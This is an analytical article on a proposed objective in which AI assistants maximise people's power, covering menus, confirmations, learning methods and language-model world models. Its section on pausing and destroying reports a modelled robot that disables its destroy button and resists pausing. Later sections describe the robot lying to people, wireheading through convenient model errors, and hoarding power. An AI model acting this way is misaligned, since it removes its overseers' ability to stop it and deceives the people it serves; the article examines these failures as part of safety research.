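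Soft maximisation gives only limited protection. With βᵣ at 5, a robot that mistakes a mirror for a doorway, and so overrates the plan to hang it by one bit, is still 32 times as likely to choose that plan as a correctly rated plan that is equally good. Lowering βᵣ to 1 reduces this to a factor of two, but equally weakens the robot's preference for real improvements. Even with βᵣ at 5, the robot picks the best action only 3 per cent of the time when there are 1,000 alternatives that are each one bit worse.

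A soft maximiser will also occasionally do something terrible. The 2025 paper discusses a switch that destroys the world, which such a robot would press with some small probability. The paper suggests having the robot plan as if it will make more mistakes than it actually will, which would keep it away from such switches.

### Menus, confirmation and commitments

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from this objective in very simple models. One concerns how many options to offer. Suppose each of *k* actions leads to a different goal, and the person picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), where β measures how rational they are. Individual power is then highest at

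*k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

which is about 19 options when β is 3 and ζ is 2.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Limiting the menu is clearly an improvement on empowerment, which always favours more options. But when β = 3 and ζ = 2, the person still chooses wrongly from the best menu almost half the time. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the best menu size is close to a half for any β, unless the person is very irrational. With ζ = 5, the robot would offer about five options and the person would usually get what they wanted. Most residents would probably prefer that, so the symmetry argument for ζ = 2 looks weak as a guide to design.

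The robot also asks people to confirm their orders. Suppose the resident presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. The robot acts once it has received an order and a set number of confirmations, and starts again if the answers differ. With γₕ = 0.99, the resident's capability is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks for one confirmation. In the 2025 version it asks for two, because the calculation there did not discount the time taken by the first attempt.

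These figures are for a robot that cares only about people's present power. One that cares about the future would ask more often, since a resident who has not yet confirmed an irreversible order can still change their mind. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will eventually obey, because otherwise the resident could not reach the goal. But their model guarantees this by having the robot commit in advance.

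The robot has a reason to make such commitments. Suppose it can make tea or coffee, and the resident has two buttons:

- If the robot simply makes tea, the resident can reach one goal, which is 0 bits.
- If the buttons have no labels, the resident has to guess. Each drink has a chance of 1/2, which gives −1 bit.
- If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, a resident who presses the right one 90 per cent of the time has 0.70 bits.

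With ζ = 2, the labels are worth having as long as the resident succeeds more than 71 per cent of the time. This works in the 2025 version only if the robot assumes that people expect the least helpful action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose that assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. The 2026 version needs only the assumption that people give some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out. It proves that committing is at least as good as not committing if the person is perfectly rational and the robot can bind itself to a complete plan. Nobody could take in all the details of such a plan, so Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping similar goals and giving each group a button.

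The same reasoning should make the robot follow useful social norms. If it expects most drivers to keep right and to rely on others doing so, it should predict that driving on the left would cause collisions and reduce everyone's power.

### Pausing and destroying the robot

A robot that helps people has a reason to stay switched on. To see how strong that reason is, Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can reach an effective 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot can disable its pause button, its destroy button or both. A working button adds one goal, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99.

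In most cases, the robot leaves only the pause button working. It does so if it expects the person to keep it paused for less than about one-eleventh of the time. But this limit depends on how useful the robot thinks it is. If the person could reach only 50 goals without it, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would therefore be harder to pause.

The exact limits depend heavily on how goals are counted. The 2026 paper describes the 100 and 90 as power, measured in bits, but its calculation treats them as numbers of goals. If they were bits, the limit would be about one in 1,000. In the calculation, a pause button also adds one goal, but under the paper's own rule for combining unrelated choices, it should double the number of goals. With 100 and 90 goals, the robot would then always allow a pause.

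The robot is much less willing to let people destroy it, because they would permanently lose its help. In the 2025 version, if the robot expects a 1 per cent chance at each step that the person will use the destroy button, it always disables the button. At 0.1 per cent, it leaves the button working only if the person could still reach about 92 of the 100 goals without the robot. The model leaves out the possibility that the robot has become dangerous, which is the most obvious reason to destroy it.

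A suggested addition would partly correct this. The robot would assume a small chance that it will break down, or become corrupted and try to *minimise* people's power. It would then have a reason not to let people become dependent on it, and probably also to leave them a way to stop it.

### Algorithms and a first experiment

For a small world that never returns to an earlier state, a computer can calculate every quantity exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a two-phase learning method. In the first phase, the program learns how each person would act to pursue each goal. In the second, it keeps that model of people fixed while it learns what they can achieve and how the robot should act.

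The second phase is harder because what people can achieve and what the robot does depend on each other. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure about the second. Even the model of a single person can have several solutions. In one example, a person who expects to make mistakes later sees little point in taking the right action now, so they take it less reliably, which makes the expectation correct. The equations for this person have three solutions, in which they act correctly 52, 59 or 72 per cent of the time.

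They tested the method on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from a green square. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach the square, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way.

This shows that the method can produce useful help without information about the person's goal. But Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant had already learned to open a door by counting the squares another agent could reach. The experiment does not test the features that set this objective apart, such as its treatment of mistakes, and it could not test the treatment of inequality because there was only one person on the grid.

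The 2026 paper contains no new experiment and leaves large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper. Two studies from November 2026, both with Heitzig as an author, examine parts of the proposal, but neither tests a robot that pursues the proposed objective.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations. The researchers made agreement easy by treating every outcome as a possible goal and every person as perfectly rational, and by setting ζ to 1. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with individual power averaged only 0.58. The choice of measure would therefore often change what an assistant did, even in situations not designed to separate them.

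### World models written by language models

This proposal depends on a world model that contains the right people, actions and consequences. Nobody could write one by hand for every new situation, so in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write them from plain descriptions. This produced 410 world models, some for simple games with known rules and others for open-ended situations.

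Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the checks for internal consistency, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' version. The usual fault was extra structure. For one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions had ruled out, and produced a model with 101 states. In the open-ended situations, most of the language models instead left out things they should have included.

Naming a country also changed the results. For a scenario about power in the workplace, Llama 3.3 wrote a world with 8 states when the setting was India and 16 when it was the United States. If the robot calculates people's power from such a world model, the country's name could change its estimate.

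Some of these findings may be less serious than they sound. Two different models of a situation can both be reasonable, and the comparison counts some harmless differences in detail as errors. In the games, the language models also had to answer with their reasoning switched off. Identical requests often produced different game models, so one sample per country is not enough to separate the effect of the country's name from ordinary variation. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the errors would affect a robot's estimate of power or its choice of actions.

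### The choice of goals

Goal-attainment power solves the problem of worthless options only if those options are left off the list of possible goals. *Goal Revelation* illustrates this with a person who has four possible goals and three steps. One assistant blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to them. The other lets the person reach any goal they choose. Empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and 3.7 bits with the second. Individual power correctly ranks the second assistant higher, because the switches are not on the list of goals.

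If every pattern of switches is a possible goal, the keystroke recorder scores almost as high as it did under empowerment. A resident who types 100 characters, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake on each, has a 37 per cent chance of producing any particular text. With 64 keys and ζ = 2, their individual power is about 597 bits before discounting, compared with 600 bits of empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list could distort the results, for example if some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their remedies is to make every possible state a goal, so nobody has to choose a list that could be wrong or open to manipulation. But this would put every recording back on the list. It would also make the score depend on how finely the world model divides up outcomes, and a language model that split one outcome into four would add up to 2 bits to the score.

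*Goal Revelation* does not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself. A further paper has been announced on how an AI with this kind of objective could manipulate the choice of its own goals.

### Options that people want to use

Unlike empowerment, this objective can reflect the harm of a drug that removes people's will to act. It works less well when people want to use up their options.

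Heitzig and Potham calculate when a robot would give someone a pill that puts them into a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. With 100 other goals and γᵣ = 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million.

That seems reasonable for a coma, but the same logic applies to the resident who wants to spend £1,000 of their savings on a trip. Suppose being able to book the trip adds one goal to their 100, and going on it leaves them with 90 from then on. With γᵣ = 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the robot allows the booking only if the resident is very unlikely to go, with a chance below about 1 in 1,100 at each step.

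The underlying problem is that the score depends on what people *could* achieve, not on whether they achieve what they want. Using a model of human behaviour does not change this.

### False beliefs, convenient errors and the robot's own power

Because the score depends on how people behave, the robot can sometimes raise it by misleading them. The 2025 paper gives an example that we can adapt to the flat. Ann and Ben each decide whether to clean the kitchen, and their chances of reaching their own goals are:

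| | Ann's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only Ann cleans | 1/3 | 1 |
| Neither cleans | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Ann does better by cleaning if she expects Ben not to, and by leaving it to him if she expects him to clean. The same is true of Ben. If their beliefs are accurate, only one of them cleans, which gives an aggregate of −3.32 bits when ζ is 2 and ξ is 1. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will not clean, they both clean and the aggregate rises to −1.83 bits.

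Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since it increases the pair's total power. But if people knew that a robot lied whenever it calculated that a lie would help, they would stop believing what it told them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. This would reward the robot for sharing its predictions, although a large enough gain in power could still outweigh the penalty.

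The robot could also mislead itself. In the menu of 19 options, a person with a rationality of 3 has 2.40 bits. If the robot's model put their rationality at 5, it would calculate 3.92 bits, although nothing had improved for them. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such "convenient" but inaccurate models, which they call wishful thinking. This is close to wireheading, since the score rises through an error in the measurement. Hibbard's argument implies that a robot that judged its plans by its present model would not deliberately adopt such an error. But a training process that rewarded high scores could still favour models that contained it. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

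The robot may also gain more power than the people it serves. Suppose it opens boxes of ten switches for a person who can read the labels on only three in each box. It hands over those three and moves on, because handing over the rest would take time and help nobody. After ten boxes, the person has 30 switches and the robot has 70. The robot would also use the switches it kept if that were the only way to open the next box.

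Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this matters as long as people are gaining power as well. But the score is calculated as if the robot will keep behaving as planned. A resident who can do almost nothing alone, but whose robot obeys every order, counts as very powerful. If the robot broke down, the resident would lose that power, and if someone else took control of it, the resident would also face an opponent with 70 switches. The assumption that the robot may become corrupted is therefore more important here than its place among the optional additions suggests.

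### Taking account of what people want

Heitzig and Potham start from the hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic robot could be both safe and useful. They also propose a middle ground, in which the robot starts without knowing people's goals but learns about them from what people do. It would weight each goal in the formula for individual power by the probability that the person has it.

Suppose the resident stands between a study and a hall that leads to three other rooms. Without weights, the robot prefers the hall side because it offers four goals (the hall itself and the three rooms), while the study offers only one. If the resident has asked for the study and the robot is 90 per cent sure they mean it, the study has a weight of 0.9 and the four goals on the hall side have a total weight of 0.1, so the robot helps them into the study.

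Designers could set how quickly the robot learns about goals and how quickly it forgets. A robot that forgot quickly would keep other options open in case the resident changed their mind. One that never forgot would behave more like an ordinary assistant, with the same risks. It could misread what the resident wants, and if the weights it gave to goals followed the resident's future wishes, it could gain by steering those wishes towards goals that are easy to reach.

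The 2026 paper also discusses using power as a limit instead of a target. The robot would help its user with whatever they wanted, but only through actions that it did not expect to leave people's aggregate power below its present level in the long run. A patient robot would then allow the resident to book the trip, because their savings grow by 5 per cent a year and would be back above £10,000 in about two years.

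The limit does not work when people's power is going to fall anyway. If the resident is dying, their options will shrink whatever the robot does, so the robot may not be permitted to do anything, even fetch a glass of water.
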